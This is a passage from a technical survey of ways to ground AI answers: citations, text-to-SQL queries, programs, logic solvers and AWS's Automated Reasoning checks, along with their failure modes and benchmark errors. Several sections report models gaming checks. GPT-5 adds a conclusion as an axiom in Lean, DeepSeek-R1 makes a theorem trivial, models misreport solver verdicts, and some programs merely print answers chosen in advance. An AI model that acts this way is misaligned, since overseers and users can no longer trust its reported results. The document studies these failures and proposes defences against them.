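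These results come from one small model, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how it produces its answers, so it is unclear how much the two processes overlap. Their method also requires access to the model's internal values, which commercial providers don't usually offer.

### Whether reliance matters if the passage supports the claim

If a passage fully supports a claim, it may not matter how the model found the claim. People often remember a fact first and look for a reference later, and a reader can check the reference either way. Support is also easier to test than how the model found the claim, since the test requires only the claim and the passage. On this view, a builder should put any available effort into support.

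One argument for requiring an answer to rely on the documents it cites is that readers can't always check whether those documents support it. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where documents are complex and checking a claim against them may require expertise. Readers in these fields may trust an answer because they believe it came from the cited document.

Whether a model relies on the source it cites also matters when that source changes. Suppose a manual gives a maximum safe pressure of 6 bar, and a model answers "6 bar" from memory and cites the manual, which fully supports the answer. If the manufacturer lowers the limit to 5 bar, a model that relies on the manual will give the new value, but one that answers from memory may still give 6. Checking answers against the old manual can't distinguish the two models, because both answer 6 bar.

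A model that starts from a remembered answer may also cite only the passages that agree with it. Each claim would have support, but the answer could leave out a passage that contradicts it.

Reliance adds little for a single answer that an expert checks in full. It matters much more in a system that answers thousands of questions from documents that change, because nobody will recheck every answer after each update.

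Builders can rule out some failures of reliance by limiting what the model sees. In VeriCite's second stage, the model has only one passage while it writes a statement, so no other passage can influence it. But the statement may still come from the model's memory, and the final stage puts all the passages back into the input. To test for memory, the builder can change a value in the passage, such as 6 bar to 5 bar in a manual, and ask again. If the model still answers "6 bar", it did not rely on the manual for that answer.

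## Answering by database query

A model that cites a manual may still have answered from memory. A database makes this less likely, because the model writes only the query and the database supplies the values. But the model still has to translate the question into a query, and that query can run without an error and compute something the user didn't ask for.

### From question to rows

Suppose a video shop has a table called `film` that lists each film's title, rental price and rental period in days. A user asks, "How many films cost more than $5 to rent?" The system takes these steps:

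1. Software gives the model the question and the database's schema, often with some sample values.
2. The model writes an SQL query, here `SELECT COUNT(title) FROM film WHERE price > 5`.
3. The database checks the query and runs it.
4. The database returns rows of values, in this case one row with one number.
5. Software prints the rows, or the model describes them in a sentence.

The fifth step can misreport a correct result, which a later section covers. For the steps before it, a builder can guarantee four things.

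| Guarantee | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The query parses | A grammar mask, or the database's own parser | The mask's grammar describes a different dialect of SQL |
| Its tables and columns exist | The database, which rejects unknown names | SQLite may treat an unknown name in double quotes as text |
| It can't alter data | A database account that has permission only to read | The account can call a function that changes data |
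| The rows are exactly what the query computes | The database engine | Several rows tie and the query requests only one, so the engine may return any of them |

The SQLite exception matters because many small applications use that database. If the model misspells a column name and writes `WHERE "prize" > 5`, SQLite may compare the word "prize" with the number 5. SQLite treats any text as greater than any number, so the condition is true for every film and the query counts them all.

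Database permissions protect the data more reliably than a grammar that allows only `SELECT`, since in some databases a `SELECT` can call a function that writes. A query with read-only access can still reveal salaries, so the account should have access only to what the user may see. None of the four guarantees rules out `SELECT 6`, which returns a number without reading any table. Code can reject such queries by checking that each output column comes from stored data.

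PICARD, an early constrained decoder, enforced the first guarantee and part of the second. In *PICARD* (2021), Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau added a parser to an ordinary language model to reject invalid tokens at each step. To save time, the parser checks only the model's few most probable tokens. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) shows it rejecting an empty `count()` and a reference to a `vocal` table in a database without one. According to *Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval* (2023), PICARD almost eliminated invalid SQL. But ServiceNow's *PICARD algorithm achieves state-of-the-art performance for text-to-SQL* reports an accuracy of 75.1% on Spider, a set of questions about databases the model had not seen, so nearly all of the remaining errors must have come from valid queries.

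When Li and colleagues, whose engine sorts parser stacks into classes, tested models on 1,034 Spider questions, masking with an SQL grammar still made every model more accurate. But many recent systems let the model write freely and then check the query. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) describes one that first runs small queries to see how the database stores its values, such as "CA" for California. After the model writes the main query, the database checks it with the command `EXPLAIN`, which doesn't run it, and then runs it. Code also checks the query against the question's wording. For example, if the question contains "unique", the query must remove duplicates. The model gets up to five attempts to repair a query that fails.

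### Why a failed query is safer

When a query fails, the user sees an error and knows there is no answer, but a query that runs and computes the wrong thing returns a number without any error to warn the user.

*SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a bank's database. The question was how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women. The model's query searched for the gender "Female", although the database stores "F", and it also got the branch name wrong. It returned 0, which might make a user suspicious. With both values corrected, the query would return 23. That answer looks reasonable and all four guarantees hold for it, but the right answer is 26. The error arises because the query matches clients to accounts by comparing client numbers with account numbers. Both columns exist, but their numbers are unrelated.

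A query can also be correct for one reading of a question and wrong for another. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of a request for the "average rental price per day". Suppose the video shop has two films that each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging the two films' daily rates gives $2, while dividing the total price by the total number of days gives $1.50.

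| Interpretation | SQL | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: average the films' daily prices | `AVG(price / days)` | ($3 + $1) / 2 | $2.00 |
| B: divide the average price by the average period | `AVG(price) / AVG(days)` | $6 / 4 | $1.50 |

Both are reasonable. A customer who compares films probably wants A. The owner may want B, because renting out each film once brings in $12 over eight days, or $1.50 a day. If a system returns "$2.00" without mentioning the choice, the user can't tell from the number that it made one.

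Such choices can change important conclusions. Xu and colleagues cite an influential study that reported that high public debt slows economic growth. The study averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. After other economists corrected the data and counted each year equally, average growth in high-debt countries was 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%.

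### How often models report the choice

To measure silent choices, Xu and colleagues wrote sets of three requests that differ in only one respect. One request specifies interpretation A, another specifies B, and the third leaves the choice open. If a model answers both specific requests correctly but returns only A for the open one, it could have computed B but didn't report it.

To find choices that real questions leave open, the researchers looked for benchmark questions that a model answered wrongly as worded but correctly when given an exact description of the intended query. Their software, SpecBridge, generated new queries on 12 databases, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote requests around the same kinds of choices. Code and two reviewer models approved 307 sets. Two of the researchers then kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation. The results cover 204 of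 these, all involving types of choice that existing benchmarks do not always settle the same way.

The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to provide SQL for other interpretations that the request supports. The models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly, so they mostly had the skill to write SQL for each interpretation. The table shows how often each model returned both interpretations of an open request, counting only sets where it had answered both specific requests correctly.

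| Model | Returned both interpretations |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

In 72% to 94% of the sets where a model missed an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly when asked for it directly. Responses mentioned the choice in 38% to 70% of all 204 sets, depending on the model, but this didn't always help the user. For the film request, GPT-6 Luna mentioned the choice but gave only A.

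The models did worst on ties. If a user asks for the ten largest orders and two orders tie for tenth place, the system can return ten rows or eleven. No model returned both versions for more than one of the 22 sets about ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that the request contains no hint of this choice, because it lies in a `LIMIT` clause that the user never mentioned.

Users can't solve the problem by learning which interpretation a system prefers, because the preference varies between datasets. The models' main answers followed the usual benchmark convention in 76% to 91% of cases on the sets about ties and counting, but the preference reversed on questions from BIRD, another widely used benchmark. Running a model several times usually didn't reveal the choice either. Five samples of SQL alone contained both interpretations for at most 14 of 55 requests, while a single Sonnet response with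 an explanation contained both for 34.

Of each model's 204 scored responses to specific requests, at most one raised a choice that the wording had already settled. This is encouraging, because users would soon ignore reports of choices if a system made one for every question.

Claude models wrote the requests and judged the explanations, which could have favoured Claude. The researchers repeated these steps with GPT-6 Sol and found no sign of such a bias. Their selection of sets doesn't explain the low rates either, since the rates on the unfiltered sets were even lower, at 11% to 48%. But each set tests only one choice, and a real question may leave several choices open.

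### What benchmark scores measure

A text-to-SQL benchmark pairs each question with a reference query. It counts a system's query as correct if both queries return the same result on a test database. When a question has two valid interpretations, the score depends on whether the system picked the one used in the reference query.

Xu and colleagues found that the answers to 156 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions change under another interpretation. They confirmed 79 questions where both interpretations were valid. On these, four models scored 25% against BIRD's references and 57% when either interpretation counted as correct. BIRD's scoring would not have rewarded a system for reporting both.

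Conventions also differ between authors. When a question asks for an extreme value, such as the tallest superhero, the reference queries in BIRD and most of Spider return one row even if several tie. But for questions Spider took from two older datasets, only 21 of 247 reference queries do this.

Some of these conventions look more like mistakes. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts transactions and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Someone who asks "how many accounts" surely wants 55, though Xu and colleagues treat this as an open choice. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, classify such duplicates as errors, along with queries that drop tied rows. They also found that models learn to leave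 duplicates in. After training on BIRD's uncorrected questions, a model removed duplicates in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

Other reference queries are wrong under any interpretation. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), SQL experts reviewed examples with the help of an AI agent and found problems in 52.8% of a 498-question subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 published reference queries for Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder benchmark. These figures include ambiguous questions. One question was about pupils in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query used a column that includes kindergarten. Another reference query swapped latitude and longitude.

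The errors also affect which system appears to be best. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems on them. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and other systems moved by up to nine places. The ranking on the uncorrected examples was close to the ranking on the full development set, but it correlated only weakly with the ranking on the corrected examples. A builder who picks a system from the BIRD leaderboard may therefore be picking the one that best reproduces the benchmark's errors.

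A wrong query can also return the same result as a correct reference query by chance. In an example from Zhu and Choi, the reference averages a customer's order totals, while the model's query averages the prices of individual items. The results agree because each of that customer's orders contains one item. During training, a tool that compares the logic of two queries found a difference in 32.8% of the queries that had returned the right result. Some of those differences may affect results only on data that would never occur in practice, but a builder should still test queries on several versions of the data, including some with ties, duplicates and missing values.

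### How accurate the best systems are

On corrected questions, text-to-SQL now performs about as well as human experts. Zhu and Choi trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 2,500 expert-checked examples. On a set of 498 BIRD questions with expert-corrected questions, hints and reference queries, it answered 93.8% correctly. With the original flawed questions and hints but corrected reference queries, it reached 93.0% by generating 16 queries and choosing the most common result. Human experts scored 92.96%, but on a different part of BIRD. The best earlier system in the comparison, which used GPT-5.2, scored 88.2% on the fully corrected version and 82.9% on the other.

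Accuracy is much lower on larger databases and longer queries. Zhu and Choi trained a second model, Qwen3-235B, with a simpler version of their method. The model scored 37.0% on the part of Spider 2.0 that uses SQLite, and 55.6% on Spider 2.0-Snow when it chose among 128 queries. Databases in Spider 2.0-Snow average 812 columns. Most of its public reference queries contain errors, so some of those failures may be due to errors in the benchmark.

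Zhu and Choi examined 64 remaining failures of their best model on the two BIRD versions and attributed 44 to ambiguous questions. For "Fresno schools", the reference query selected schools in Fresno County, while the model selected those in the city of Fresno. For "single-bonded molecules", the reference query included any molecule with at least one single bond, while the model included only those whose bonds are all single.

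The other 20 failures were the model's own errors. In 12 of these, the query left out a condition that the database required. For example, one table mixed schools with other entries, and the query didn't exclude them. The result looked normal but contained too many rows.

Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that interpretation is now the main difficulty. Their four models correctly answered 49% to 74% of 100 held-out BIRD questions as originally worded. When the models received an exact description of the reference query instead, they answered 96% to 100% correctly. The description also supplied details such as the required columns, so ambiguity explains only part of this gap. But better SQL writing can't close the gap, because the original questions don't contain the missing information.

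### Returning several labelled answers

One way to deal with an open choice is to answer every interpretation. Xu and colleagues' method, Decide-Then-Answer, does this in three steps:

1. The model lists the possible interpretations and writes each one as a complete request.
2. The model answers each interpretation in a separate call, up to a maximum of four.
3. Software runs the queries, drops any that fail and merges identical results.

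The user sees one answer, with the others as labelled alternatives. For the film request, the system would show $2.00 as the average of the daily prices and $1.50 as the average price divided by the average period. If the model lists only one interpretation in the first step, the system gives one answer without alternatives.

The researchers tested the method with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. It covered every interpretation for about 13 percentage points more of the open requests than a prompt that simply asks for alternatives. With Sonnet, the method covered both interpretations for 78 of 111 open requests, compared with 64 for the prompt. The gain over a system that always returns one answer was 63 points, with no loss of accuracy on clear requests, but this overstates the method's benefit because such a system can never cover two interpretations.

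Labelled answers therefore make unstated choices of interpretation less common but can't rule them out, because the system still depends on the model to identify the possible interpretations. The model missed at least one for about a third of the open requests and for more than half of the questions in AMBROSIA, a separate set with ambiguous wording.

Merging identical results keeps the answer short, since the user sees a choice only if it changes the result. This works for a single question, but if the user saves the query as a monthly report, two interpretations that agree today may differ next month, so the software should store the chosen interpretation with the report.

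### Asking the user to choose

A system can instead ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question before it runs a query. *AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turns each ambiguous phrase into a multiple-choice question. If a user asks about drivers born after the end of the Vietnam War, it offers 29 March 1973 and 30 April 1975 as possible end dates. The user can also skip the question or type another answer. The paper gives no accuracy figures.

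Commercial products differ in how they handle ambiguity. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst declines questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives. Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question if the people who set it up have instructed it to.

Asking the user to clarify a question takes their time. In a simulation with AMBROSIA questions, one in five of them ambiguous, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked. However, the simulated user always recognised the right interpretation, while a real user who sees two numbers may choose the more convenient one. Asking before showing any numbers avoids that temptation, which may matter for figures in a financial report.

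With both methods, the final query must also reflect the user's choice. Many systems, including AmbiSQL, rewrite the request after the user has chosen. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting usually preserves the choice but may lose something else, such as a formula or a column. When they left the request unchanged and added one sentence stating the user's choice, the models computed 80.7% of the interpretations correctly. The two rewriting methods they tested scored 8.5 and 10.5 points lower.

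Clarifying questions have the same weakness as labelled answers, because a system can only ask about choices it detects. In Lin and colleagues' tests, described earlier, models detected only about a quarter of ambiguous questions, even after a warning that questions might contain errors.

### Approved queries and defined measures

A builder can also have experts settle the interpretation before anyone asks the question. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi, 2025) describes TeCoD, which reuses queries that an expert has checked. Suppose an expert has approved a query for the total that client 617 paid in 1998. Software replaces the client number and the year with blanks to make a template. When a user asks what client 200 paid in 1997, a small trained model matches the question to the template. Constrained decoding then reproduces the approved query and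 lets the language model fill in only the blanks.

On BIRD questions that had a matching template, accuracy rose from about 60% when the models were only shown similar examples to almost 90% with TeCoD. Most of the remaining errors were wrong values in the template's blanks. In one case, the model used 3539 as both the amount and the account number, but the account number should have been 3.

Matching is the weak point because, as Jivani and colleagues note, a wrong template guarantees wrong SQL. Their matcher found the right template for 92% of the BIRD questions that had one, and correctly rejected all templates for 89% of those that didn't. If half of 100 questions had a template, about 46 would get the right one, and 5 or 6 others would get a template that didn't fit. So at least a tenth of the answers from approved queries would come from the wrong query. The software can help users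 notice a wrong match by printing the template's approved description with the blanks filled in, such as "Total paid by client 200 in 1997".

One of the stronger models scored slightly higher on BIRD when the prompt told it to follow the template (90.4%) than when the decoder forced it to (88.1%). The researchers suggest that a capable model can sometimes recover from a badly matched template. But a builder who lets the model depart from the template can no longer promise that an expert approved the query.

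Approved queries also limit what users can ask. Jivani and colleagues studied the questions that executives at a large bank sent to its database administrators. More than half would have matched an earlier question, but 30% were of a kind that nobody else had asked. TeCoD lets the model write its own query for unmatched questions. If every answer has to come from an approved query, the system must refuse those questions or pass them to a person.

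Defined measures are less restrictive. A semantic layer is a set of definitions between users and the database. Experts write the formula for each business measure once, and every query uses that formula. Xu and colleagues name LookML and the dbt Semantic Layer as examples, and Cortex Analyst can write SQL from such definitions. If the video shop defines "average daily price" as the average of the films' daily prices, the answer is always $2.00. The model can still combine the measure with any filter or grouping.

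But experts can settle only the choices they foresee. The definition doesn't determine what to do if two films tie for the highest daily price, or whether to include films without a rental period. The owner who wanted $1.50 will get $2.00 unless the shop defines a second measure, so the answer should show the measure's name and formula.

### Detecting errors automatically

Gong and colleagues built SQLens to find wrong queries without human help. It combines a model's own review of the query with warning signs from the database, such as a condition that matches no rows or a join to a table the query doesn't need. A classifier then estimates whether the query is wrong.

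SQLens, which flags queries that are likely to be wrong, was tested on BIRD queries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in four systems. Between 53% and 82% of its warnings were right, and it caught 45% to 76% of the wrong queries. Asking the model whether its own query was correct caught only 8% to 43%. Some warning signs were very reliable. In one system, all 40 queries with an abnormal result were wrong. SQLens can also try to repair queries, and with a basic prompt it fixed 66 wrong ones and broke 16 correct ones. The grading relied on BIRD's original references, so some queries marked wrong may have been right.

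A silent choice between interpretations usually passes such checks because the query is correct for one of them. Even a rule meant to catch missing requirements can fail to detect it. For words such as "largest", Tian and Zhang's rule accepts a query that returns only one row, even if the query leaves out other rows tied for largest.

### What a person has approved

The remedies differ in what a person approves and which questions they cover.

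| Remedy | What a person approves | Questions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved queries | An expert approves the entire calculation in advance | Those that match a stored query |
| Defined measures | An expert approves the formula for each measure in advance | Those that use a defined measure |
| Clarifying question | The user approves an interpretation before the query runs | Any, but it helps only if the system notices the choice |
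| Several labelled answers | The user picks an interpretation after seeing the results | Any, but it helps only if the system notices the choice |
| Automatic error detection | Nothing | Any |

A person's approval doesn't rule out errors. An expert who approves a query has checked its SQL, but the system may later match it to a question it doesn't answer. If a user chooses an interpretation instead, the SQL may still not implement what they meant, and they usually can't check it.

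A builder can combine the remedies according to how serious an error would be. The video shop could allow only approved queries for the figures in its tax return. For everyday questions, it could define its most common measures and let the model write the rest of the query, with labelled answers for any choice the model detects. Code can also handle some choices without the model. When a query selects the top ten rows, for instance, the software can check whether the eleventh ties with the tenth and alert the user if it does.

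## Answering through a program or a logic solver

Some questions need more than a query. If a user wants a growth rate based on figures from several reports, a model can write a short program, which software called an interpreter then runs. To determine whether a company's rules entitle a customer to a refund, the model can translate the rules and the customer's situation into logical formulas, and a solver works out what follows from them.

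### From PAL to current systems

An early system of this kind, *PAL* (2022), gave the model example problems solved by programs that did not state the final answer. The model learned to end its own programs with a line such as `answer = tennis_balls + bought_balls`, and Python did the addition. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) places *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu and colleagues, 2023) in the same line of work. *Logic-LM* (2023) applied the idea to logic. A model translates the problem into a symbolic language, a solver computes the answer, and a model or a set of rules turns it back into words. The paper describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

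Many current models alternate between writing text and running code, so they can also answer without the interpreter. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, trained a small model, THINC-4B, to write one brief plan and then reason only in code. On competition mathematics, its final answer appeared in the output of its code 99.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for ReTool, an earlier system, and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent. A builder can prevent answers that don't come from the program by having the software print the program's output as the answer.

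### What a run guarantees

With that change, the answer is always what the program computes. Anyone can repeat the run and get the same result if the builder saves the program, its inputs and the software versions, and the program doesn't use random numbers, the current time or live data.

A logic solver adds a stronger property called soundness, which means that it never derives a conclusion its premises do not entail. Premises P entail a claim H if no possible situation makes P true and H false. The solver looks for situations where P and H are both true and for situations where P is true and H is false, and its verdict depends on which of these exist.

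| P true and H true | P true and H false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Impossible | H follows from P |
| Impossible | Possible | H contradicts P |
| Possible | Possible | P doesn't settle H |
| Impossible | Impossible | P contradicts itself |

The last row needs its own check because contradictory premises entail every claim, so software that looks only for situations where P is true and H is false would report that anything follows. A solver may also run out of time, leaving the system without a verdict.

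As with a database query, none of this ensures that the translation matches the question or the source.

### Typed-in and fetched numbers

A company's revenue was 380 million in 2024 and 412 million in 2025, so growth was (412 − 380) / 380, or 8.4%. If the model types 408 instead of 412 in its program, the interpreter cannot detect the error and returns 7.4% on every run. Hwang and colleagues describe the same problem in mathematics, where a model makes an arithmetic mistake in its text and copies the wrong value into the code as a constant.

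The remedy is to make the program fetch every input from the source by key, that is, by the name under which the source stores it:

`old = get("revenue", 2024)`

`new = get("revenue", 2025)`

`growth = (new - old) / old`

The model no longer types either value, so it can't mistype one. To guarantee this, code has to scan each program and reject any number that isn't a key, such as a year, or a permitted constant, such as 100. The values also have to be in a structured source already. If a model extracted them from a PDF, any copying errors it made are in the table, and the program will return them unchanged.

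Two other errors remain. Suppose the same table holds a revenue forecast of 395 million for 2025.

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct keys and formula | 8.4% |
| Wrong key: fetches the forecast for 2025 | 3.9% |
| Wrong formula: divides by the 2025 figure | 7.8% |

All three programs pass the scan. A reader might notice the mistake if the keys and the formula are printed beside the answer, but not from the numbers alone.

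A model can also introduce errors when it retypes values between steps. Hwang and colleagues regard THINC's intermediate values as verified because the interpreter produced them. But in the examples that taught THINC its format, each block of code ran in a fresh process, and the prompt told the model to type in the values it needed from earlier results. A builder can avoid this retyping by keeping variables in memory from one block to the next.

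### Programs that print an answer already chosen

A program can also skip the calculation. If a model works out in its reasoning that a meeting should start at 10:00 on Tuesday, it can write a program that only prints "Tuesday, 10:00". The answer then follows from the program, and running the program again gives the same answer, but no software has checked the time against anyone's calendar.

Amonkar and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had three open reasoning models write 2,000 programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and planning tasks, and told them to leave the solving to the programs. In 85% of cases the model did at least some of the solving in its reasoning anyway. Most programs then solved the problem again from scratch. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took at least part of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 of these only printed the answer. One model,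 GPT-OSS-120B, wrote 40 of the 47, all for the same kind of scheduling problem.

When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong, while 32% of the 84 that computed their own answer were right. When the answer in the reasoning was right, all 26 programs that printed it passed, so grading only the answers doesn't show whether a program computed its answer or just printed it.

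One wording of a warning in the prompt cut GPT-OSS's printing programs from 40 to none, and another cut them to one. However, some programs still fixed part of the answer in advance, for example by visiting people in an order the model had chosen in its reasoning. The researchers got better results by replacing each value with a placeholder, such as `T1` for a time, and supplying the real values only when the program ran. In tests with two models on two scheduling tasks, this removed 97% of the solving from the reasoning with no loss of accuracy.

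Fetching by key has the same benefit if the builder also keeps the values out of the prompt. A model that isn't given 380 or 412 can't calculate 8.4% beforehand. It may still have learned a well-known company's revenue in training, which is another reason to scan for typed-in numbers. But the method only works when the values can be separated from the structure of the problem, and a model can't translate a contract clause, for example, without seeing it.

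### Formulas that mean something else

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, uses a rule about parental leave as an example in its documentation: full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible. In SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, the rule is

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

where `=>` means "if … then". A model could easily produce one of these instead:

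| Mistranslation | Effect |
|---|---|
| If full-time or over 12 months, then eligible | A part-time employee with two years' service qualifies |
| If eligible, then full-time and over 12 months | The solver can never conclude that anyone qualifies |
| Eligible, with no condition | Everyone qualifies |

Each formula is consistent, so a solver accepts it and reasons from it without error. Even the correct formula determines who is eligible without excluding anyone else, so the solver can't conclude that an employee with six months' service is ineligible, which may surprise users. The author of the rule probably meant "only these employees", and someone has to decide whether to add that restriction.

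Conclusions drawn from contracts often depend on unstated assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples from a dataset of non-disclosure agreements according to strict logic. In 71 of them, a claim originally labelled as supported followed only with an extra assumption. For example, one clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure.

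Wang and colleagues told five models to write such assumptions out as formulas. The models also added assumptions that had no basis in the contract, including obligations that outlast the agreement. A sound solver treats an invented premise like any other, so it may prove a claim that the contract doesn't support.

The researchers also asked the models to report the solver's verdict on the formulas, and ran the solver separately to compare. The models often reported that a claim followed or was contradicted when the solver found that the premises didn't settle it. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid inputs, Qwen's rate was 28.6%. The system should therefore take the verdict from the solver's output, not the model's report.

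Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, checked whether models make a problem provable by translating it unfaithfully. They gave two older models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 303 logic problems to translate into Lean and prove. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, 87% to 99% of its outputs compiled, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof.

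The results were worse when the models first wrote the axioms (the premises in Lean) and were then given them back and told to add only a proof. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it had sometimes mistranslated the premises when it first wrote them.

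In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs another premise linking Tokyo to those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the statement correctly but couldn't complete the proof, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It had written in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

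Software can prevent GPT-5's error by taking only the proof from the model, adding it to the stored axioms, and rejecting any proof that declares a new axiom. DeepSeek-R1's error is harder to catch because its output was consistent throughout. The model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed this error.

A translation can also turn an invalid argument in the text into a valid one, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls "silent correction." A solver that checks a chatbot's reasoning would then accept an argument the chatbot never made.

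### A commercial checker

AWS sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how it works. Language models translate the policy document once into variables and rules. For each answer, several models translate the question and answer into premises and claims that use the same variables, and a solver compares these with the rules.

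The solver can find possibilities that a language model overlooks. In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that it isn't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted this reply. The solver found that the visitor could get in for about $35.34 by buying discounted credits.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* states that the translation "may contain errors", while the solver's step is "mathematically sound". An and colleagues use "soundness" differently. They report a soundness of 99.4%, meaning that 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals. A checker that rejected every answer would therefore score 100%, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention.

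An and colleagues ran 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, using policies that no person had reviewed. The service approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. They defend this trade-off by arguing that a company can revise a rejected answer or pass it to an employee.

The customer is responsible for approving the translated rules, but review is optional. To help experts who don't know formal logic, the service produces a report that links each rule to sentences in the source. The report also scores how accurately the rules represent the document and how much of it they cover. In a test on an airline's refund policy, a review that took several hours raised the number of correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. Only about a third of the test cases were new to the reviewed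 version, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions.

The airline's policy shows the kinds of contradiction and ambiguity that reviewers have to settle. An early sentence denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section made an exception for those whom the airline had refused to board. The model translated both as strict rules, so they contradicted each other. The policy also offered refunds for delays of at least five hours, but it was unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway could claim one, and only the airline can clarify that.

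When the service can't translate part of an answer, it lists that part and checks the rest. A result of "valid" therefore covers only the translated claims. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the service may still return "valid".

The service bases each response's overall result on the most serious finding, but AWS's ranking of findings omits the one for untranslated text. A program that reads only the overall result could therefore release an answer that the service only partly checked. AWS advises customers to treat untranslated text as a warning. A builder who promises that every claim has been checked should block the answer instead.

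### Comparing the checks on a translation

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests whether translating a logical formula back into English can reveal translation errors. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into logic again without seeing the original rule. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law.

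At first, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. After up to three rounds in which a model located the faulty step and repaired it, 79% to 86% passed. But an entailment model classified the English versions of about 16% of the passing rules as unrelated to the originals or contradicting them. In a small blind review, one of the researchers judged 13 of 14 passing formulas faithful, but also 8 of 11 failing ones.

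The method can miss errors in the first translation. If that translation drops a condition, the English version and the second formula will lack it too, so the two formulas will match and the rule will pass. If the last two translations are perfect, every rule passes, however bad the first was. The solver's comparison mainly tests the later steps, and Claude located the fault in the last step in more than half of its diagnoses. To test the first step, someone has to compare the English version with the original rule.

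Independent translations all start from the original text, so they don't share this weakness. In An and colleagues' test, requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. Disagreement can show that the source is unclear, as *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found for medical-device software. If the user's question is unclear, AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends asking the user to clarify it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models can make the same mistake.

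Test cases check the consequences of a rule. A person writes a question and its expected verdict, and the system has to reach the same verdict. For the leave rule, good cases would include an employee with exactly 12 months' service and a part-time employee with two years. AWS's solver can also generate situations from the translated rules. If it generates a part-time employee who must be eligible under those rules, an expert can see that a rule is wrong without reading any formulas.

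Human review can catch errors that the other checks miss, but it gets harder as the number of rules grows. When An and colleagues ran the service on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Few reviewers could keep track of how so many rules interact.

| Check | Catches best | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translating back, with a solver comparing formulas | Formulas that a model can't restate consistently | A condition lost in the first translation |
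| Several independent translations | Unclear wording and one model's slips | Mistakes that all the models make |
| Test cases | Wrong verdicts in the situations tested | Errors in any other situation |
| Human review | Missing exceptions and unintended readings | Interactions among many rules |

A builder can combine these checks to focus experts' time where the software is weakest. Software can translate each rule several times and send the rules whose translations disagree to an expert first. For the other rules, the expert can compare the English version with the original, which takes no training in logic. The software can automatically rerun the test cases whenever the policy changes.

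## Carrying results into the written answer

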